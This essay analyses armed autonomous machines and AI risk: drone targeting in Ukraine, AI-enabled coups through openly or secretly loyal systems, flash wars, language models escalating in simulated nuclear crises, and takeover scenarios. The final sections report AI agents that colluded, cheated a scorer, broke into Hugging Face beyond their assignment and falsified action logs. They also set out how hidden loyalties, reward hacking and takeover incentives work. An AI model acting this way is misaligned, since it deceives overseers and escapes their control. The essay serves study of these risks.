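A government that prefers to keep people in charge may still worry about what its enemies will do. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions, but faster.

A simple game illustrates this worry. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or automate them. The numbers are hypothetical. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

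| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by automating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

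Now suppose the machines sometimes hit the wrong target or fire on their own side, so a state that automates alone gets 2 instead of 4. If B keeps approval, A now prefers to keep it too, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual automation is stable too, because a state that kept approval against an automated rival would still get 0 instead of 1.

Which of the two outcomes occurs then depends on what each state expects of the other. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will automate, and let x be what a state gets by automating alone. A does better to keep approval as long as

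3(1 − q) > x(1 − q) + q

which for x below 3 means that q must be less than (3 − x) / (4 − x). With x at 2, A holds back if it thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to automate. If better machines raise x to 2.5, A holds back only if it puts the chance below a third. Once x reaches 3, any suspicion at all is enough to make A automate. Restraint that rests on the machines' faults therefore weakens as engineers correct them.

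Hill and Gerras have something like the first version in mind when they write that "simple game theory" will lead Russia and China to develop empowered military AI. They add that authoritarian rulers have a further motive, because machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them. Both versions of the game simplify the choice. Real states make it repeatedly, and they can automate missile defence while still requiring human approval for other attacks. They also can't easily tell from outside whether a rival's drones wait for approval, so their estimate of q may be little more than a guess, and a frightened government will guess high.

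### Who picks the target

How far armed forces have actually gone is easy to exaggerate, because the word "unmanned" covers very different machines.

| | What a person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers the machine and decides when it attacks | Carries out the commands |
| Automatic guidance in the last seconds | Picks a particular target | Keeps the target in view and steers into it, even without a radio link |
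| Machine choice of targets | Chooses an area and the kind of object to attack | Finds an object of that kind and attacks it without asking |

A weapon is autonomous only if it chooses its own targets. Some such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until an enemy switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into it. Nobody tells the drone in advance where the radar is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, citing an earlier survey by Bode and Watts, count at least 24 models of such loitering munitions in 16 countries. Their targets now include vehicles and individual people as well as radars, although manufacturers and governments are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in battle.

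### Drones in the war in Ukraine

Most of the drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled. According to a CSIS report summarised by The Decoder, about 10,000 of roughly 2 million drones in 2024 were equipped with AI, or half a per cent. That share has very probably risen. According to Expert, in late 2025 Reuters described Ukrainian drones that can guide themselves in the last seconds to a target their operator has chosen, even if the link fails. At about the same time, the Russian state company Rostec announced mass production of a camera system that finds possible targets for attack drones.

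Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that people usually approve the targets of loitering munitions, but that several reports describe Ukrainian ones attacking without approval at the end of their flight. Some of these reports may concern munitions that were following a target somebody had already picked, which would be a much smaller step.

Alexander Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claimed to New Scientist that about two years earlier an army unit near Bakhmut had sent ten of his quadcopters towards the front in what he called "Terminator mode". According to HuffPost Greece's account, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then attacked whatever their AI model recognised as a target, with no video or other link to anyone. Pilots later flew remotely controlled drones over the area to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyi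 said the targets had included a couple of soldiers and a lorry.

If this is true, machines killed soldiers whom no person had picked out. But there is no recording of the attacks, and Kokhanovskyi didn't supervise the test himself. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the deaths as the manufacturer's claim, which seems right. Kokhanovskyi also has a commercial interest. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the final stage, and he wants Ukraine to change its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at that stage. He described the test as a one-off that the army never adopted more widely.

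A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. A small drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that Russian operators had sent the drone to that station and its software then selected a target there by itself. The software had probably learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and never reached them.

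Investigators found no antennas for remote control on drones of this kind, which alone proves little because a drone could follow a programmed route. They also found small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, containing unencrypted images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the journalists saw these computers in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, so part of the case depends on the July drone having been of the same type. The account also comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings are confirmed, the July attack is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

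International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian officials have described two other Russian drones, the V2U and the MS001, as choosing their own targets. Both use the same type of Nvidia computer. An army can therefore attempt autonomous targeting with electronics that a student could buy for a robotics project.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had decided to attack gas tanks, picked the petrol station and launched the drone, leaving the drone little to choose. He considers the Harpy's abilities comparable. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drone would still count as autonomous if it selected the tank itself, but Sparrow is right that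 this was a small part of the decision. Leaving that part to the drone still removed any chance for a person to see who was nearby and call off the attack.

### Ground robots and the position nobody stormed

Zelensky made his best-known claims about robots in an address to arms workers on 13 April 2026 (President of Ukraine, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace*, 2026). He said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered without any Ukrainian losses. He also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months, which is roughly 240 a day.

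In the address, Zelensky didn't say when or where the position was captured, or who held it afterwards. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that he may have meant an operation by the Khartiya brigade of the National Guard, but he didn't name a unit. Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the announcement mainly publicity, though they agreed that it showed how important unmanned systems had become. The figure of 22,000 missions also comes from the government. Zelensky said that lives had been saved more than 22,000 times, which would be true only if every mission would otherwise have killed a soldier.

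Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in an article on Dawat Media 24 that a human operator has so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots. Neither claim is therefore about autonomy, and the Russians who surrendered had probably given themselves up to people watching a screen a few kilometres away. Walsh also says that rough terrain and electronic warfare can still stop the robots. Much of their work is carrying ammunition and food forward and bringing wounded soldiers back, and some brigades report that robots deliver up to 70 per cent of their front-line supplies.

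The supply runs may matter more for a future robot army than the captured position does. No army can fight for long without supplies, and until recently only soldiers and drivers could carry them to the front. Few people object to a machine that carries water, so Ukraine has handed much of this work to machines without any argument about killer robots.

### Libya, the United States and China

The most cited case from before the war in Ukraine is the fighting in Libya in 2020. The drones there included the Turkish Kargu-2, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the weapons that can recognise and attack particular people without an operator. No one has proven that any Kargu-2 used that ability in Libya.

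The United States has announced plans for large numbers of autonomous machines but has been more cautious about letting them make decisions. Its 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands or even tens of thousands of autonomous drones and vehicles within 18 to 24 months. This target is not evidence of how many entered service. In 2017 the US Army also set a goal of running fully automated supply convoys at some point between 2021 and 2030.

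The Americans have gone further in automating the search for targets. Their Maven system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted messages, and marks possible targets on a digital map. According to Expert, the operator still decides whether to strike, but if Maven's map is all the operator sees, there is little basis for refusing. NATO has also adopted Maven. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop*, a paper from the US National Defense University, that the US defence department is rapidly expanding its use of AI, including through a platform called GenAI.MIL, to relieve people of routine tasks. They describe a range of systems, from tools for analysing data to increasingly autonomous ones.

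China has published goals rather than results. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that in 2020 China's leadership made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of its plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. Chinese law also requires companies to help the state's security services on request, which gives the army access to civilian AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that China and Russia have both set 2028 to 2030 as the target for starting large-scale automation of their forces, and that China wants its Wing Loong drones to rely less on remote operators.

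These plans are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want, but they don't show how many autonomous drones or robots Chinese units have, or what the machines may do without permission. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and would then grow by about a third a year to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. That total includes software that schedules repairs as well as software that picks targets, so it doesn't show how much machines may do without permission either.

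### What armed forces have kept for people

The fourth premise is wrong if it means that armed forces would refuse to delegate tasks to machines. They are willingly handing over steering, supply and the search for targets. In a few cases, most of them disputed, they have also let a machine choose which object or person to hit. Expert observes that this does not require anyone to create an army of terminators, because people delegate one task at a time. For example, a ministry that buys guidance software to defeat jamming intends only to get a better drone.

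The premise is more plausible if it is about command. No machine in these cases decided to go to war, chose a campaign's objectives or sent itself into battle. Even the drones in the alleged Bakhmut test went where a unit had sent them. Ukraine faces nearly all the pressures at once, yet it reportedly still forbids fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, so even strong pressures can be resisted. But Kokhanovskyi says that officials are already discussing with the industry whether to relax the rule, and a government that is losing ground might drop it within a day.

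Armed forces also still need people for more ordinary reasons. Someone has to charge the batteries, load the explosives, free robots stuck in the mud and take custody of prisoners. If each of the 50,000 ground robots that Zelensky ordered needed two people to drive, load and repair it, the fleet would need 100,000 people. Better software would reduce the need for drivers well before the need for mechanics. Each reduction would free soldiers for a government that is short of them, and would also leave it with fewer people who could refuse an order.

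## Machine forces that obey a few people

Human involvement protects a society only if a force depends on many people, some of whom would refuse to attack their fellow citizens. The fewer people a government needs to carry out its orders, the more easily a small group can capture it. If twenty people build and command a robot army, humans are involved at every stage, but everybody else may still have to obey those twenty. The argument from human involvement doesn't account for this case because it puts all of humanity on one side and the machines on the other.

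### When soldiers refuse

Rulers rely on soldiers, police and officials to arrest opponents and clear the streets. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd of supporters outside. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the building. The plotters had thousands of troops in the city, but their coup collapsed within three days.

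In Beijing two years earlier, too few people refused. Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square and went to prison for it. His army went in under other officers, and on the night of 3 June soldiers began shooting their way into the city centre. They killed at least several hundred people.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calls reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. One of its examples comes from the Watergate affair. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third in line carried out the order. The refusals caused an outcry that helped start the impeachment proceedings against Nixon.

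Refusal can therefore leave a ruler with nobody to do the job, as in Moscow, or alert others with the power to intervene. A machine that obeys silently removes both of these checks on the ruler.

### How many people a plot needs

The calculation for keeping a secret works for refusal too. If each of the n people a plot needs refuses independently with probability p, and one refusal ends it, the chance that everybody goes along is

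(1 − p)^n

With p at 1 per cent, a plot that needs 1,000 people has a 0.004 per cent chance of success, while one that needs ten has about a 90 per cent chance, even though its members are no more ruthless.

In practice, people don't decide independently. Soldiers in a unit have the same training and hear the same news, and most of them want to be on the winning side. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios, forbidding them to obey the generals. Many then refused at about the same time, and the revolt was over within days. If the generals had controlled the radio, the same conscripts might have gone along with them.

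Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the plot looks certain to win, in which case nobody refuses. Otherwise, each person refuses with a probability of 2 per cent. The average probability of refusal is still 1 per cent.

| People needed | Chance of success if they decide independently | Chance if refusal depends on how the plot looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 57 per cent |
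| 1,000 | 0.004 per cent | 50 per cent |

Shared beliefs hardly change the small plot's chance of success, but they raise the large plot's chance from almost zero to about even. A large number of participants is therefore much weaker protection than the simple formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that one refusal is enough, which is often false. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first, which is more than 2 per cent, twice the rate in the example. But the commander didn't need them, and the others killed about 1,500 people.

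### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The report notes that today's systems fall far short of this. It describes three ways such AI could let a few people seize a country.

Machines might be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. Nobody notices the problem until he gives an illegal order. A human soldier can face the same conflict, but she can see for herself what is happening around her. An AI system often knows less about its situation, and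 the people in charge could give it false reports. In a constitutional crisis, even honest developers might not know whose orders it should follow.

This is probably the most plausible of the three, because it requires no conspiracy at the start. A president can want obedient machines for ordinary reasons and only later discover what they allow him to do.

Loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build its successors, and eventually an army might buy robots whose software came from those systems. The robots would pass the army's tests and obey its officers until he told them to do otherwise. Forethought distinguishes this from an ordinary back door, which makes a program do one fixed thing in response to a rare input. A secretly loyal system would pursue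 its real master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does.

The report accepts that inserting such a loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult at present. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Detection methods will improve too, so hiding a loyalty may not always be easier than detecting one. Detection depends heavily on whether auditors have AI as good as the developer's and can inspect the training data. It also depends on how many employees still follow the research closely enough to notice something odd, and this number falls as AI takes over more of the work.

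The remaining danger is that a small group has the most capable AI to itself. It could use this AI to hack the army's existing robots, disable some and use the rest to impose martial law. This would be easiest if most military software had a common design, because a few flaws would then expose many machines at once. Or the group could make its own weapons. Forethought agrees that a private army is virtually impossible to hide today, but expects this to change once AI can do both the design and the factory work. In its example, a company has replaced all its employees and earned trillions of dollars when the government tries to break it up. The chief executive then orders his robots to manufacture tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital.

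Hacking seems the more serious of these two worries, since it needs no factories. In the drone example, the government already knows it faces a monopoly with a huge robot workforce, so it has had plenty of warning, which it may have ignored.

AI could also help with a traditional coup, even before it replaces any soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, often because they seemed inevitable. Forethought imagines officers who all consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the army supports the coup and that resistance is pointless. This would put everyone in the case from the table above where nobody refuses.

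### A thousand copies of one soldier

If a thousand robots run the same software and receive the same information, they will probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. In the formula, they count as roughly one person rather than a thousand.

Running the same model on every robot could in principle make a robot army harder to misuse than a human one. If developers could make that model refuse illegal orders 99 per cent of the time, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that the whole force refused. If ten people each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that any of them refused would be less than 10 per cent. But if somebody retrained the model the night before a coup, no robot would refuse, so the protection depends on the few people who can change the software.

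Many of Forethought's proposals are meant to increase that number again:

- Developers would train military AI to obey the law and to refuse orders that break it. Independent teams would test it on a very wide range of situations, including absurd ones.
- No one person would command enough machines for a coup. Small groups of machines could answer to different officers, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Or large groups could act together only after several officials had approved, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.
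- Armies would buy from several suppliers, and the suppliers would use AI from different developers.
- Every autonomous weapon would have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.
- Factories that could quickly switch to weapons would need oversight, whatever they normally make.

Buying from several suppliers lowers the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's machines would be enough to carry one out. Suppose there are two suppliers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of selling secretly disloyal machines. If a coup needs both suppliers' machines, the chance that a plotter has enough is 1 per cent. If either supplier's machines would be enough, the chance is 19 per cent, which is worse than relying on one supplier. Forethought therefore wants each supplier's share to be too small for a coup. This may be hard to arrange, because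 it says a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

The off-switch has a similar weakness, since a plotter who got hold of it could shut down the machines defending the government. The report tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. That would make a massacre harder, but a coup might only require machines to surround a parliament and block the roads. Requiring several signatures looks more promising. Collecting them would take too long when missiles have to be shot down, but a decision to send thousands of robots into the capital can wait an hour.

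A determined leader could try to abolish all of these rules. The report argues that some can't be changed without other people's consent, such as the terms in a supplier's contract, and that many would-be dictators are opportunists who act only when they see an easy chance. The point about opportunists is a good one, but contracts are weaker protection, because a government can threaten a supplier or switch to a more compliant one.

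### Whether a tyrant could find the staff

Participants in an online debate from the years of the Predator drone tried to estimate how many people a tyrant would need for a robot army. One used the combined workforces of Microsoft and Boeing, about 270,000 people, as a rough guide to the staff needed to design and build it, then doubled the number to allow for maintenance and supplies. The total was less than half a per cent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. The argument was that one person in 200 would surely take such a job for the money.

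Others objected that the robot army would need a sizeable workforce compared with the real US armed forces, which have only a few million members. One of them applied the figure of one in 200 to the whole US population, which gives about 1.5 million people, and argued that nobody could pay that many to make illegal weapons, or keep them quiet. This is convincing about a private tyrant, but it doesn't apply to a state that orders the machines legally, for its own defence, and later gets a different leader, because the people who built them would have had no reason to refuse. One participant guessed that each election had a 5 per cent chance of producing somebody who would abuse such a force. If so, the chance of at least one such leader over 12 elections would be 46 per cent.

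The participants also disagreed about whether drones save labour. According to US Air Force figures quoted in the debate, keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. But an F-16 can stay up for only about four hours, so it needed up to 25 people per hour in the air, compared with seven for the Predator.

Once the first robots existed, a tyrant might use them to force people to service the rest. A sceptic pointed out that this is difficult when the people being threatened also fuel and load the robots. Machines from one base could threaten the crews at another, but that would start a civil war within the tyrant's own forces. The objection holds as long as robots need frequent servicing. If they could run for weeks without it, a small loyal crew might be able to intimidate a much larger number of people.

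### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, chief executive Elon Musk raised the question of who would control millions of robots. According to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), an investor had asked what made it hard to bring the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, to market. Musk talked about the difficulty of making hands and the lack of suppliers, then asked whether shareholders could later remove him if he built "this enormous robot army". He said he wouldn't feel comfortable building it without at least "a strong influence" over it.

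Shareholders were about to vote on a pay package that could greatly increase Musk's stake, then 13 per cent, according to Futurism. Musk said he wanted a share of the votes in the mid-20s, enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

Futurism wondered whether Musk was thinking of using the robots as soldiers. Nothing else on the call supports that. He described Optimus as a worker and a future surgeon, and most likely used "army" to mean a very large number of robots. He was also campaigning for votes at the time, which gave him a reason to make the stakes sound high.

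Shareholders approved the package. To earn all of it, Musk has to meet goals that include selling at least a million robots within ten years, according to Mint's *Inside Elon Musk’s Optimus robot project*. Workers were still making each robot by hand in January 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla has since started a production line designed for a million a year and plans to deliver robots to other companies from the end of 2027. Musk gives roughly the same date for large-scale production in EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), though Tesla has missed his targets for Optimus before.

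Even if the robots never carry weapons, the remark raises a problem. Musk assumed that whoever runs the company will have power over the robots, and the check he described was that shareholders could dismiss him. But shareholders need weeks to call a meeting, and a software update can reach every machine in a day. Musk said on the same call that an update would make millions of existing Teslas self-driving. If Tesla can also change what its robots do after selling them, the people who approve updates will have more control over the robots than their owners do.

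Suppliers might act as a check by refusing to provide parts. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, Musk said that no supply chain for humanoids existed, so Tesla would have to make the parts itself. That would leave fewer outsiders able to refuse. But by September 2026, according to Teslarati, Tesla had certified three other companies to mass-produce components for Optimus, and each of them could slow production by stopping deliveries.

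### Crews, rivals and cautious generals

Suppliers and maintenance crews can do more to stop a long war than a coup. A coup may be over in three days, and charged batteries and stockpiled ammunition could last that long. Afterwards the new ruler would need electricity, food and spare parts, and the people who provide them could go on strike. Forethought expects strikes to fail once AI can replace the strikers. Until then, a ruler who had seized the capital with machines would have to win over or frighten a large workforce.

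Rival forces are a more immediate obstacle. A plotter who controls some of a country's machines has to deal with the rest of the army, the police and perhaps foreign governments, and the possibility that they might fight could deter him. But in a coup, other forces often wait to see who is winning, and machines that moved at once could decide the outcome before those forces chose a side.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to prevent capture by one person. Officers don't want a supplier or an ambitious colleague to take over their weapons, and Forethought itself expects them to be careful with fully autonomous systems. They already take this kind of precaution with nuclear missiles, which two officers must act together to launch. That rule protects against a rogue officer, but not against a president who gives the order. Generals can restrain their subordinates much more easily than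 their commander-in-chief, and a ruler who fears his generals may want machines because they answer only to him.

In the online debate, one sceptic guessed that replacing soldiers with drones might raise the chance of a tyrant seizing power in the United States from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and considered that too small to worry about. Nobody can measure such a probability, but even this guess implies that the risk would triple.

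A plotter would also have to trust his machines completely, because he would have got rid of the people who might have noticed something wrong with them. Forethought warns that if an AI system had only pretended to share his aims, his coup might succeed for a while, until the system took power from him.

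## How a machine force could slip out of human control

A plotter could lose his army to an AI that had only pretended to obey him. A government could also lose control of a machine force that it had built openly, with parliament's approval, to defend the country. This could happen in three ways. The machines might escalate a clash before anyone could step in, a misaligned AI might turn the weapons on their owners, or the country might come to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would mean defeat.

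### Escalation at machine speed

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Scharre raises the possibility of a "flash war", in which machines react to one another so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. Stock markets have already had a similar accident. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down steeply within minutes, and they recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In one important futures market, the fall stopped after the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could do this because every buyer and seller used it, but two hostile armies have no equivalent body that could pause the fighting.

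Rare mistakes become likely when machines meet often enough. Suppose drones from two rival armies meet 5,000 times a day along a border, and in one meeting out of 10,000 a drone mistakes a harmless movement for an attack. The chance of at least one such mistake in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39 per cent

The mistake leads to a battle only if the other side's machines respond and the exchange continues. If a response comes every two seconds and an officer needs five minutes to understand what is happening, there will have been 150 responses before the officer can intervene.

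A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nearly two minutes to cover three kilometres, so a clash between small drones can't spread across a country in seconds. Missiles leave less time to react. In either case, the machines' commanders could still order them to stop once they understood the situation, unless the fighting had cut communications. A fast-moving error would therefore be more likely to start a war nobody wanted than to create an army that stayed outside human control.

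People have sometimes prevented such errors because they had a few minutes to think. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Rodriguez, protocol required Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, to report an attack, but he didn't because he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more missiles. A program that followed the protocol would have passed the warning on, though nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have retaliated.

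### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Speed would be less dangerous if AI systems tended to hold back when they were unsure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

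Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted their opponent's next move. Each then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

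The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats rarely worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action that an accident then escalated to all-out war.

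The rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side could win by gaining enough territory. A model that made a concession would usually have lost ground. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a real leader would also have to think about millions of dead citizens and his own family. The models also played assigned roles, including a leader known for unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk. No people played under the same rules, so we can't tell from the percentages whether the models were more reckless than humans would have been. But Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

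The games also provide no evidence about speed, because no turn ended until both models had chosen. Payne points out that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that newer models may behave differently. He expects AI to help with selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis.

The difference in GPT-5.2's behaviour between games with and without a deadline is the most useful result for an army that wants to test such a system. Without a deadline, the model used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost to every rival. With one, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its matches. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not fully explain the change. Even so, officers who had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have mistaken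 it for a cautious adviser.

### A misaligned AI that people have already armed

An AI building its own army would need permits, workers and secrecy, unless people had already put it in charge of the factories and the weapons. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) considers this the most likely path to catastrophe. In his scenario, before anything goes wrong, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, operate robots, write most code and make most trades. They would also fight any war. People still take part, but they rely on AI to tell them what is going on.

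As fewer people understand the details, people increasingly judge AI systems by their results and leave most of the monitoring, including law enforcement, to other AI systems. Christiano doesn't think this is bad in itself, since most people already depend on systems they don't understand. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems acting together could at some point overpower humanity, but they wouldn't try, and people would have good reason to believe this before letting them become that powerful. In 2023 he thought people would probably be fine even if every existing deep-learning system turned against them at once.

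Christiano's account of why AI systems might try to take over starts with training that rewards measured results. A system can sometimes get a better score by corrupting the measurement than by doing the work. It might write code that passes a test without working, or falsify a log to hide an error. When people catch and penalise this, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only when nobody can find out. In the extreme case, the surest way to protect a high score is to prevent people from ever correcting it. Christiano did not know which lesson training would teach, but he thought that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

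A targeting system could easily learn to exaggerate what drones had seen if its score depended on hits that the drones confirmed. Attacking its owners would be a much more extreme step, and the least certain part of Christiano's argument is how far training would push a system in that direction.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells a similar story with specific dates. In one of its two endings, the United States and China both have superintelligent AI by 2028 and let it direct a rapid build-up of robots and weapons, because each fears the other. In 2029 they agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor meant to keep the peace, but the existing systems have designed it to serve their own aims. In 2030 it kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors. In the other ending, the American developers slow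 down and people keep control.

The build-up is the more plausible part of this scenario, because both governments have a reason to want it and the factories can be built openly. The scenario's dates require AI to take over AI research by late 2027, but in August 2026 Anthropic rated none of its own research as fully autonomous. Robot soldiers do little of the killing. Robots matter mainly as workers, because their labor makes the AI independent of people before it attacks.

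### How weapons change an AI's incentives

Whether an AI with hostile aims would actually try to take over depends partly on its chance of success, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has stressed. His point is easy to put into a formula. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of the best thing it could do while leaving people in charge. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth making when

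pS + (1 − p)F > B

which means that p must be greater than (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and B is 60. The AI would attempt a takeover only if it had more than a 60 per cent chance of success. With no weapons, its chance might be 5 per cent, so it would cooperate. If a government gave it command of most of the country's weapons, its chance might rise to 70 per cent, and it would attempt a takeover even though its aims had not changed. Years of good behaviour before the handover would therefore be weak evidence of how the AI would behave afterwards.

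If the AI expected its developers to retrain or replace it, cooperating might be worth only 20 to it, and a 20 per cent chance of success would then be enough to make an attempt to take control worthwhile. People could make an attempt less attractive by giving the AI more of what it wanted when it cooperated. Similarly, most people never try to overpower others whose values they don't share, because trade and the law usually serve them better.

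To reason in this way, an AI would have to make plans and carry them out, understand its situation, and care about results far enough in the future for a takeover to help achieve them. Even then, it might have a strong aversion to killing or deceiving people. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for fearing a takeover relies heavily on the assumption that AI would have many easy ways to achieve one. If there were only a few, people could block them one by one. Giving an AI command of weapons makes this harder by adding another way to take over, though an aversion to killing would count against using it.

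### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of the evidence Christiano had expected came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

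Many of the agents had been given tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible. They looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent gave out hundreds of jobs to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators assessed.

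The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that these terms were far more restrictive than those of an official accident inquiry. That version describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious, so copies of similar models don't always act alike.

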